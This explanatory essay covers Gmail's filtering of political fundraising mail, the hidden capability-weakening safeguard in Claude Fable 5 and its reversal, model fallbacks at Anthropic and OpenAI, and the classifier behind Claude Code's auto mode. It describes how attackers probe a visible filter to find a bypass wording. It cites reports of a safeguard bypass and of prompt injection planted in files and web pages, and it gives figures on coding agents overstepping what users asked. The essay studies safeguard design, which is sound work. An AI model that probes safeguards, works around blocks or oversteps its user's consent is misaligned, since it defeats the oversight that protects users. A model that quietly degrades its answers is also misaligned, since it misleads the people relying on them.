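In 2025, Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, ran a simpler test with a clearer result. It sent pairs of fundraising emails through Gmail that differed only in the donation link. Emails linking to WinRed, the main Republican donation platform, went to spam with a warning, while those linking to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue, reached the inbox, according to the conservative site Townhall. If the firm described its test accurately, the link must have caused the difference.

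The firm told Google on 30 June. PJ Media's *Google Accused of Sending GOP Fundraisers Directly to Spam* (2025) reports that Google at first blamed local settings, then acknowledged on 22 July that Gmail had labelled WinRed links as suspicious. Getting that confirmation took three weeks, even though the firm was a professional sender with a reproducible test.

On 28 August Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), warned the head of Google's parent company that partisan filtering could break the law against unfair or deceptive practices and that the agency might investigate. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), relied mostly on press coverage of the WinRed case and public comments, along with the RNC's lawsuit. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" regardless of political ideology,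 according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

The paired emails showed that Gmail treated the links differently, but not why. One likely reason is that WinRed emails hit more spamtraps, which are email addresses that belong to nobody and that companies run only to catch unsolicited mail. A sender who writes only to people who signed up should hit almost none. In the last week of July 2025, WinRed emails had nearly four times as many hits on one company's traps as ActBlue emails, according to Krebs on Security (2025), though part of the difference could come from WinRed sending more email. SURBL, which publishes a widely used list of suspicious domains, reported a similar pattern in its own traps.

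Gmail had been using SURBL's list, which had included WinRed. SURBL removed WinRed on 20 August, and on 15 September Google announced that it had stopped using SURBL's data, according to emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, an article that strongly favors SURBL. Gmail's use of the list could be a non-partisan explanation for a result that looked partisan from outside, but only Google knows how much weight Gmail gave it. The explanation also doesn't help the WinRed donors who had asked for these emails and lost them because of how campaigns had treated other people.

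*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports an estimate by economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell that filtering cost Republicans $117 million in donations during two periods of 2025. They found that first-time WinRed donations fell 75% below normal between 30 June and 15 September across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. A decision inside Google could hardly explain a fall on all three services. The $117 million equals about $823 for each of the 142,126 missing first-time donations, so it depends heavily on how much the economists assumed a new donor would give.

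The dispute continued after the list was dropped. Townhall (2026) reported in March that a group called Inbox.GOP had counted more than 12,000 campaign emails and found that 64% of Democratic emails and 46% of Republican ones reached the inbox. A count like this can show a gap, but it can't show whether the filter is responding to the party or to the party's mailing habits.

### Verified political senders

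In August 2026 Google announced a programme for political senders, open from 8 September. Campaigns must register with an election authority and pass identity checks by an outside nonprofit (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). They must also keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages counted over 14 days.

CaptainDNS points out that Google's documentation doesn't promise that verified campaigns will skip the filter or reach the inbox, and doesn't explain how verification affects filtering. Campaigns can now find out what Google requires of them, but they still can't see how Gmail filters their mail.

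In a pilot from September 2022 to January 2023, Google exempted participating campaigns from ordinary spam detection. When a campaign's first message arrived, Gmail asked the recipient whether to keep receiving its emails. This left the decision to the person who knew whether the emails were wanted, but it added a question for each campaign. The 2026 documentation describes no such question. Recipients can still unsubscribe, block a sender or mark a message as spam, but they are most likely to do so with messages that reach the inbox.

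## The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 and its reversal

An email filter that blocks silently leaves the recipient with nothing, but an AI service can also answer a request and make the answer worse without telling the user. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a safeguard that worked this way, then gave up the secrecy within about two days.

### A fourth safeguard

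Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three of its new safeguards were visible. If a filter flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic listed these three safeguards in its launch announcement but left out a fourth. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, pointed out the omission.

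The fourth safeguard was described on page 13 of the system card, Anthropic's 319-page report on its safety tests of the model. It applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, the design of machine-learning chips, and systems for training a model across many computers. Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests in ways that "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*).

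Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of extra or selected weights (the numbers a model learns in training) instead of retraining the whole model.

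Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the card and specified that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model," but some news reports got this design wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting to a lesser model, and added that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction. The difference between rerouting requests and weakening Fable matters because Opus 4.8 is a known product with published test scores, while people outside Anthropic couldn't look up how good a weakened Fable was.

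Selectively weakening a model without side effects is also hard. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company called apparent distress in the model. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. It also expected that version to have little effect beyond the intended one, but users couldn't check this.

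Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is about 300 requests per million, far fewer than the 10,980 flags in the earlier email example. The estimate doesn't include how many of those 300 requests the safeguard would flag by mistake.

The safeguard could also affect a much larger share of a single laboratory's requests than the average. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent ten times as much traffic as the average customer, they would account for 1% of all traffic, and about 3% of their requests would get a weakened answer. A laboratory that sent 1,000 requests a day would get about 30 weakened answers without knowing which ones they were.

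### What the critics objected to

Critics objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. Anthropic defended the restriction mainly by arguing that Claude could speed up work on dangerous systems by other developers, who might not have adequate safeguards. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. After the backlash, a spokesperson also cited national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that foreign adversaries could use Claude to optimise their own chips.

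Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, thought Anthropic had this backwards. He doesn't want to slow down research on AI that improves itself, but he argued that if that is the aim, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. The frontier then wouldn't advance, and no company would gain a dangerous lead. His argument only works if nobody else uses the best model to build a better one, and some would surely try.

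Others worried about how far the restriction would reach. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, suggested it would hamper people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic maintained that the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected. But the essay on silent safeguards describes asking many friends in AI safety research whether their own work would trigger the filter, and almost none could tell.

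Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He considered the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why the company hadn't used a visible filter for AI research too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the claim that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

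The secrecy also caused a problem for outside evaluators. Critics feared that academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A test of AI engineering may consist of the tasks the filter is designed to detect. If an outside laboratory got a lower score than Anthropic had published, it couldn't tell whether Anthropic's figure was too high or the safeguard had weakened the answers.

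Evaluators can account for visible flags. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of Fable 5 scores that included Opus 4.8's substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with the first method and 55.56% with the second, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. But evaluators using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task, because the tool recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event.

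### The reversal

Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time. Developers who reach Claude through their own software would get a refusal with a reason. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in its changelog.

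Users had little time to try the new version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and the company suspended it for everyone until 1 July.

The reversal dealt with the secrecy but kept the restriction. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but thought the change did not fully restore trust.

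### The argument from probing

Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, and making a safeguard robust to probing takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed the company to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

The first part of this is right. An attacker who sees that a filter has flagged a request can reword it and try again. Each attempt shows whether that wording falls above or below the filter's threshold, and after enough attempts the attacker may find a wording that gets through. Software can automate the search. The essay on silent safeguards mentions a method that used this feedback against earlier Anthropic filters. The method came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

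A deployer can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter also flags requests that fall somewhat short of dangerous. An attacker who gets just past the filter then gains little. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin" when describing its cybersecurity filters, and acknowledges that it deliberately includes requests that are probably harmless. A visible filter with a wide margin therefore produces many false positives.

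Without a notice, the attacker has to work out from the answer itself whether the filter acted. A mediocre answer could come from the safeguard or from the model's ordinary limitations, so the search becomes slower and less certain. The deployer can then use a narrower margin, which means fewer false positives. Goldman reported that when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might experience more false positives.

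But a wrongly flagged user needs the same feedback. Suppose a student training a small model for a course asks Fable why the program crashes when it runs on two machines. If the filter flags the question and the student sees a notice, the student can reword the question, try another company's model or report the mistake. The attacker also rewords flagged questions, and a provider can't limit that option to the student unless it already knows who is asking.

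Secrecy also affects rival developers and students differently. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop rival developers, who constantly measure the results of their work and can compare Claude's answers with those of other models and their own engineers. They have a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong, though the hidden design might still slow down a well-funded rival. A student who asks one question has nothing to compare the answer with, so the design would probably fool them completely.

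The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use hidden weakening, if it resists probing better, against hacking and biological weapons, where a successful attack could do more harm. Anthropic may have had more experience running filters in those areas than in this one. Yet it promised a visible replacement within two days. In the revised system card, Anthropic explained that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable sooner, and would improve precision later. So it could launch quickly with a visible filter if it accepted more false positives.

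In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Mowshowitz accepts that telling users when a filter acts gives attackers an "oracle", but argues that secrecy disrupts more people's work. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% leaves out everyone who gets a normal answer and suspects that it isn't one. He thinks a visible filter that acted on 0.3% of requests would do less damage than a hidden one that acted on 0.03% and made people worry about 3%. These percentages are illustrative, but he reports actual worry among friends in safety research, who were extremely hesitant to use Fable at all.

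### A worse answer instead of a refusal

When a filter refuses a request, the user knows to look elsewhere, but a user who gets a weakened answer may rely on it. A researcher who asks for faster training code might receive code that works but runs slowly, and pay for the extra computing time. Or the researcher might test an idea with a poor implementation, conclude that the idea doesn't work and abandon it. Colleagues who read about the failed test could then abandon the idea too.

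These mistakes are harder to undo than wrongly quarantining an email. When Microsoft's faulty rule caught legitimate mail in February 2026, engineers could release the stored messages. A weakened answer can't be restored this way, because the model never produced a better version. Even if the provider discovered the error, the user would have to ask again and redo any work based on the first answer.

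The user can't appeal either. They can complain about a bad answer, but Anthropic's staff couldn't tell from the complaint that the filter had caused it. Staff could search for mistaken flags themselves if they kept suitable logs, but they would have to judge from the text alone whether a request for help with training code came from a rival or a student.

The essay credits user complaints with making Anthropic's earlier filters more precise, and its author feared that a hidden filter could also grow in scope without outsiders noticing. Users can easily report mistakes they can see. The day after Fable's release, Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, but by the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal response. Anthropic has since narrowed its biology filter to reduce fallbacks on everyday health questions, according to Anthropic's *Improving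 Fable 5’s biology safeguards*.

Users can't count on noticing when an answer is weaker. After the safeguard had become visible, one commenter on the essay asked Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and the request fell back to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

Mowshowitz partly defends Anthropic, arguing that every AI company already inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, mostly through training, so the disagreement is about how much of this to allow. That is a fair point, but users can learn a model's trained-in weaknesses by working with it. With a hidden filter, two requests that look similar to the user can get answers from a full-strength model and a weakened one, so experience with the full-strength model is a poor guide to the weakened one.

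### General disclosure and notice in each case

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card on the day of release, including its purpose, estimated reach and some possible methods. Researchers found the passage within hours, and their objections led the company to change the policy. Without that disclosure, outsiders might never have discovered the safeguard. Notices alone couldn't have replaced it, because someone who sees a single fallback learns little about the general rule.

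But users can't tell from a general disclosure which of their answers to distrust. Suppose Fable gives a poor answer to one request in ten for ordinary reasons, and every answer weakened by the safeguard is also poor. For a customer with the average rate of 0.03%, the safeguard would cause only about 0.3% of poor answers. For the laboratory in the earlier example, where it affects 3% of requests, the figure would be about 24%. The laboratory has much more reason to suspect the safeguard, but neither customer knows its own rate. If users were notified each time the safeguard weakened an answer, both would know which answers it had affected.

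The placement of the disclosure made this worse. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it would tell users whenever one of the three listed filters caused a fallback. Someone who read only that announcement could reasonably assume that if they saw no notice, Fable was answering with its full capability.

The hidden design also fit poorly with the standard Anthropic sets for the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should avoid deceptive actions. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't fully helping. These rules apply to Claude's own choices, and the safeguard was Anthropic's choice, but a user who receives the weakened answer is misled either way.

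A notice that gives no reason, like a vague phishing warning, would do little to prevent probing here, because the attacker mainly needs to know whether the filter acted. Delaying the notice might help more. If Anthropic sent account holders a weekly list of weakened answers, an attacker would have to wait days for feedback that a visible filter gives immediately. An honest user would learn too late to avoid relying on a weakened answer, but could still recheck the work and appeal.

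Another option is to notify verified users each time the filter acts and have independent auditors check what it targets. Fable 5 produced both suggestions when the essay's author asked it about the policy, but it had searched the web and may have taken them from published criticism. Verification would let a provider give feedback to a student without giving it to an anonymous attacker. But Anthropic would then decide which AI researchers count as legitimate, and some applicants would work for its competitors.

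## Flagged requests sent to a weaker model, with notice

When Anthropic gave up the hidden safeguard, it moved requests about AI development to the visible fallback it already used for cybersecurity and biology. With this design, the user knows about the switch to a weaker model but can't overrule it.

### How a request falls back

Suppose a system administrator asks Fable to explain some odd entries in a server log. Classifiers, small AI systems trained to recognise dangerous content, check both the request and Fable's output. If the cybersecurity classifier flags either one, Fable stops and Opus 4.8 answers instead, in the same conversation. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.

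The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that request before retrying. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and the user decides whether to reword it or send it to the weaker model. If someone tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the filter blocks the request and no other model answers.

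The administrator may not have typed anything suspicious. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, and a log from a break-in may well contain the intruder's commands. If the classifiers checked only typed messages, an attacker could put the real request in a file. But an honest user who typed a harmless message has to guess which document caused the flag. In principle, the author of a web page could also include text that causes a visitor's assistant to switch to the weaker model.

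Software that calls Claude directly receives a machine-readable reason. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists three categories that can come with a refusal: "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction". Sometimes the category is missing, and the response shows only that Fable refused. Fallback isn't automatic here either, so the developer has to ask for it with each request. Otherwise the program gets only a refusal.

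Once a conversation has fallen back to Opus, later requests can go straight there without a marker in the answer. Bricken and colleagues tell developers to check a separate usage record to see which model responded. Anthropic can show a notice in its own apps, but someone using another company's app will see one only if that company passes it on.

### Harmless requests blocked on purpose

Some harmless requests fall back to the weaker model because they are in the safety margin, a buffer of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

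When Fable returned in July after its suspension, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that its classifiers are trained to tell apart. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
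| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

The safety margin overlaps mostly with low-risk dual-use requests. A harmless request that falls within it is still a false positive, but a more accurate classifier could narrow the margin and let the request through.

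A more accurate classifier wouldn't help a penetration tester. Anthropic accepts that high-risk dual use is part of security professionals' daily work, and that it differs from crime in who does it and with what authorisation. The text of a request doesn't establish either. Because the policy is to block penetration testing, a classifier that recognised it perfectly would block every honest tester.

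One boundary also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to let Fable find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can already find, but block it from finding the rest. A programmer who asks Fable to look for flaws can't know in advance which kind it would find. As other models improve, a request that Anthropic blocks today may become acceptable.

### A stricter filter in June and a looser one in August

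On 30 June, Anthropic announced a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which it had trained in response to a reported bypass of Fable's safeguards. The same bypass had prompted the US export controls. The classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

Debugging is the example given for the benign category, so the tighter filter affected some people it was never meant to stop. By Anthropic's account, the bypass had only reached behaviour inside the safety margin and exposed no dangerous capability unique to the model. The margin had arguably worked as a buffer, but Anthropic tightened the filter anyway. That is understandable, because the model was unavailable at the time and a single public bypass attracts far more attention than thousands of interrupted debugging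 sessions.

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biology is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the version announced on 7 August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions.

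That figure implies that at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false positives by Anthropic's current standard, if the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch. That condition may not hold exactly, since Anthropic reports only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology research.

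Fallback has since spread to other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, and some cybersecurity requests to either model go to Opus 4.8. How much a user loses depends on how much worse the weaker model is at the task. Its answer to a question about a blood test may be just as good, but for a long research task, the stronger model may be the whole reason the user is paying.

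Users may also pay for the blocked request. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before Fable produced any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, AI development and attempts to extract reasoning, to make coordinated attacks on its filters more expensive. It says it chose these categories because they had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which implies that the cybersecurity filter's rate is higher. If the filter wrongly flags a biologist's request, the biologist can pay for both the request that Fable didn't answer and the answer from Opus.

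### Codex switched models before every user could see it

OpenAI built a similar fallback for Codex, its coding agent, but deployed the filter before it added notices. On 5 February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that automated monitors might affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI calibrated them, but didn't mention that a different model might answer.

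According to *Cyber Safety*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, Codex sends traffic that looks high-risk to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. When OpenAI wrote this, only an early test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice when this happened, and the company expected to add one to the other versions of Codex "in the next few days". Until then, users of those versions could find out which model had answered only by checking the request logs. A statement from OpenAI, quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, also described the notices as planned.

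*Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes how a subscriber discovered the switch on 12 February. Codex became slower and felt different that afternoon, and after turning on logging, the subscriber saw that GPT-5.2 was answering. The post says the problem later returned even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI.

OpenAI had documented the substitution and intended to announce it, while Anthropic planned to keep its safeguard secret. But Codex users whose version didn't yet show a notice were in much the same position as users subject to the hidden safeguard, except that the Codex users could check a log.

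OpenAI expected the filter to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that it might flag legitimate work, but did not say how many users the filter had wrongly flagged. Public complaints can't establish that number, but they show what kinds of work the filter caught. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports that users filed between February and April, including one from someone reorganising user-interface code and another from someone in a machine-learning competition.

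OpenAI at first applied many of its checks to whole accounts, so if some requests looked suspicious, all of a person's work could be sent to a weaker model. Users could report a mistake through a feedback command, but to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex they had to join the trusted access programme and prove their identity. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

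OpenAI changed the procedure with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. If a request to Codex looks risky, a second automated check runs, and the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks. If the response passes, the original model's answer continues after the delay, and if it fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised that the new procedure would not switch models without telling the user.

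This is better for a wrongly flagged user than an immediate fallback. If the second check catches the first one's mistake, the user waits longer but still gets the stronger model's answer. But OpenAI could still treat a whole account as suspect. After many risky-looking requests, the additional checks could run on everything the account sent to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

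OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later and shorter version of the same guidance, covers ChatGPT, Codex and direct access through other software. It describes the delay and the possible block, but no longer mentions the retry button or the account-wide checks. OpenAI still tells customers that they may see a message saying it has routed their request to a fallback model.

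### Looser filters for verified users

A request doesn't show the filter whether the sender has permission to test a system. OpenAI's example in February was "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing the code or from someone who stole it. Trusted access is meant to solve this by applying a looser filter to users who pass an identity check and a review.

OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program.

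| Programme | Open to | What it loosens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Cybersecurity filters on models such as GPT-6 Sol | Standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Cybersecurity filters on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus access to specialised cyber models | Separate approval, and no individual applications |
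| Cyber Verification | Users with a legitimate defensive purpose | Cybersecurity filters on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Excludes Opus 5.5 |
| Life Sciences Verification | Life science organisations | Biology filters on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Internal research and development only |

Verification often doesn't restore full access. OpenAI offers individuals only the Blue tier, so an independent security researcher who passes every check is still subject to the standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra. Some safeguards remain even in the Red tier, and Daybreak has no effect until it is switched on. With Anthropic, a verified security professional using Fable can still be moved to Opus, and the looser restrictions apply only there. Life science organisations do better because they can get access to Mythos, which Anthropic says has the same underlying model as Fable 5.

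The checks take some effort. Individuals who apply to OpenAI must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They can no longer sign in with a password or recover the account by email, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good. These rules make sense given what a thief could do with a verified account, but they are a lot to ask of a person whose only problem is that a filter keeps wrongly flagging their code.

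Applicants also give up some privacy. Anthropic's identity checks require a physical government photo ID and a selfie, which the outside company Persona collects and holds, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona also checks businesses that apply to OpenAI, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes. A researcher who doesn't want to attach a legal name to questions about malware has to accept the ordinary filter.

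Some people can't join Daybreak at all. OpenAI doesn't offer it in every region, and people with employer-managed accounts can't turn on the security setting that individual applicants need. Approved organisations may not extend their access to customers, so a small business that buys a security tool can't benefit from its vendor's approval. If an applicant fails verification, support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some verified users' access because of its own technical error, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

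Two forum threads show how these rules can combine. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April says their work address didn't qualify for the new security setting. On the advice of OpenAI's support staff, the user opened a personal account, passed Persona's identity check and was still refused. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another applicant reports the same refusal and says Anthropic's cybersecurity programme had verified them instantly. These are two people's accounts, and OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't disclose, but neither applicant could find out what to correct.

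Wrongly refusing someone also harms security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers use such tools at scale. If that's right, the lone IT worker at a hospital in an excluded region needs the help as much as a large security company does. An identity check doesn't stop every attacker, because a criminal can have a valid passport and a plausible job. Its main value is probably that it makes misuse easier to trace and banned accounts harder to replace.

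### What a notice is worth without an override

Providers have good reason not to offer a "continue anyway" button with the notice, because someone building ransomware could also use it. A phishing warning can reasonably let people click past it because it protects the person reading it, whereas this filter is meant to detect misuse by that person.

Notice is still useful without it. The administrator with the odd server log knows that Opus wrote the explanation, and so can check it more carefully. Habituation is also less dangerous than with phishing warnings, because ignoring a fallback notice doesn't let an attack through. But a user who stops reading the notices may forget that the rest of the conversation is running on the weaker model.

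The notice is less helpful for fixing the problem, because a category such as "cyber" doesn't show whether the trigger was the user's question or the fortieth page of an attached file. Providers could reveal which it was without identifying the exact passage. An attacker who wrote both would learn something from this, but less than from the passage itself, and an honest user would know where to look.

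Reporting a wrongly flagged request mostly helps other people. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its filters, and OpenAI warned GPT-5.6 users that a thumbs-down would not immediately lift the checks on their account. Someone whose question about a lab result was sent to the weaker model on Fable's launch day would have waited two months for the improved biology filter. An administrator can release a single message from an email quarantine, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its help pages that a person will review a single flagged request and let the stronger model answer it.

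OpenAI offers a more definite appeal when it suspends access altogether. Software that sends OpenAI too much suspicious cybersecurity traffic gets a "cyber_policy" error, and the customer can temporarily lose access to the models concerned. If the customer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend just one of them, after human review and warnings, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Without identifiers, one user's requests can cut off the whole organisation. A customer who thinks a suspension is mistaken can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends.

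## A classifier in place of the user's approval in Claude Code

Filters that send a request to a weaker model are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the stronger one. A coding agent, by contrast, needs a filter because it works on the user's own computer and can delete files or publish private code while trying to help.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required the user's approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, which became the default for several plans in August 2026, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead.

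### Approval fatigue

In theory, the old design gives the user complete control, because nothing runs until they approve it. But a long task can produce dozens or hundreds of approval prompts, and the agent waits at each one, so the user can't start a large job and leave.

Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users have approval fatigue and click through by reflex, a form of the habituation that also weakens phishing warnings. The 97% figure doesn't prove this, because even a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

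Users' settings are better evidence that they were tired of approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any command that starts Python, which in practice permits almost anything, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had the same Python rule. One configuration file at the company always allowed a command that starts OpenAI's coding agent with its protections off.

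### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. A user's narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones such as the rule for Python. The classifier judges the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

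Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of the code), and Claude prepares to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier first runs a quick check that gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that check flags the command, the classifier runs a second one, reasoning about what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. Here it should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

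The second check removes most false positives. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first check flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the full process blocked only 0.4%. But the second check also lets more dangerous actions through. The full process missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

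In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, the classifier could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, even though the request doesn't mention doing so.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide a prompt injection. A separate filter scans that content and warns the agent about anything suspicious. But the removals also mean the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't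 tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. It usually finds one, so a false positive tends to result in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it has no interface for asking the user, it shuts down instead.

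### From preview to default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic вмикає автоматичний режим Клода Кода за замовчуванням* (Сизов, 2026). It reached the individual Pro plan in May (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported that day in *PSA* (2026).

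On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those three plans the following week. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval remained the starting mode for a setup meant for US health data and for programs that run Claude Code without an interactive session.

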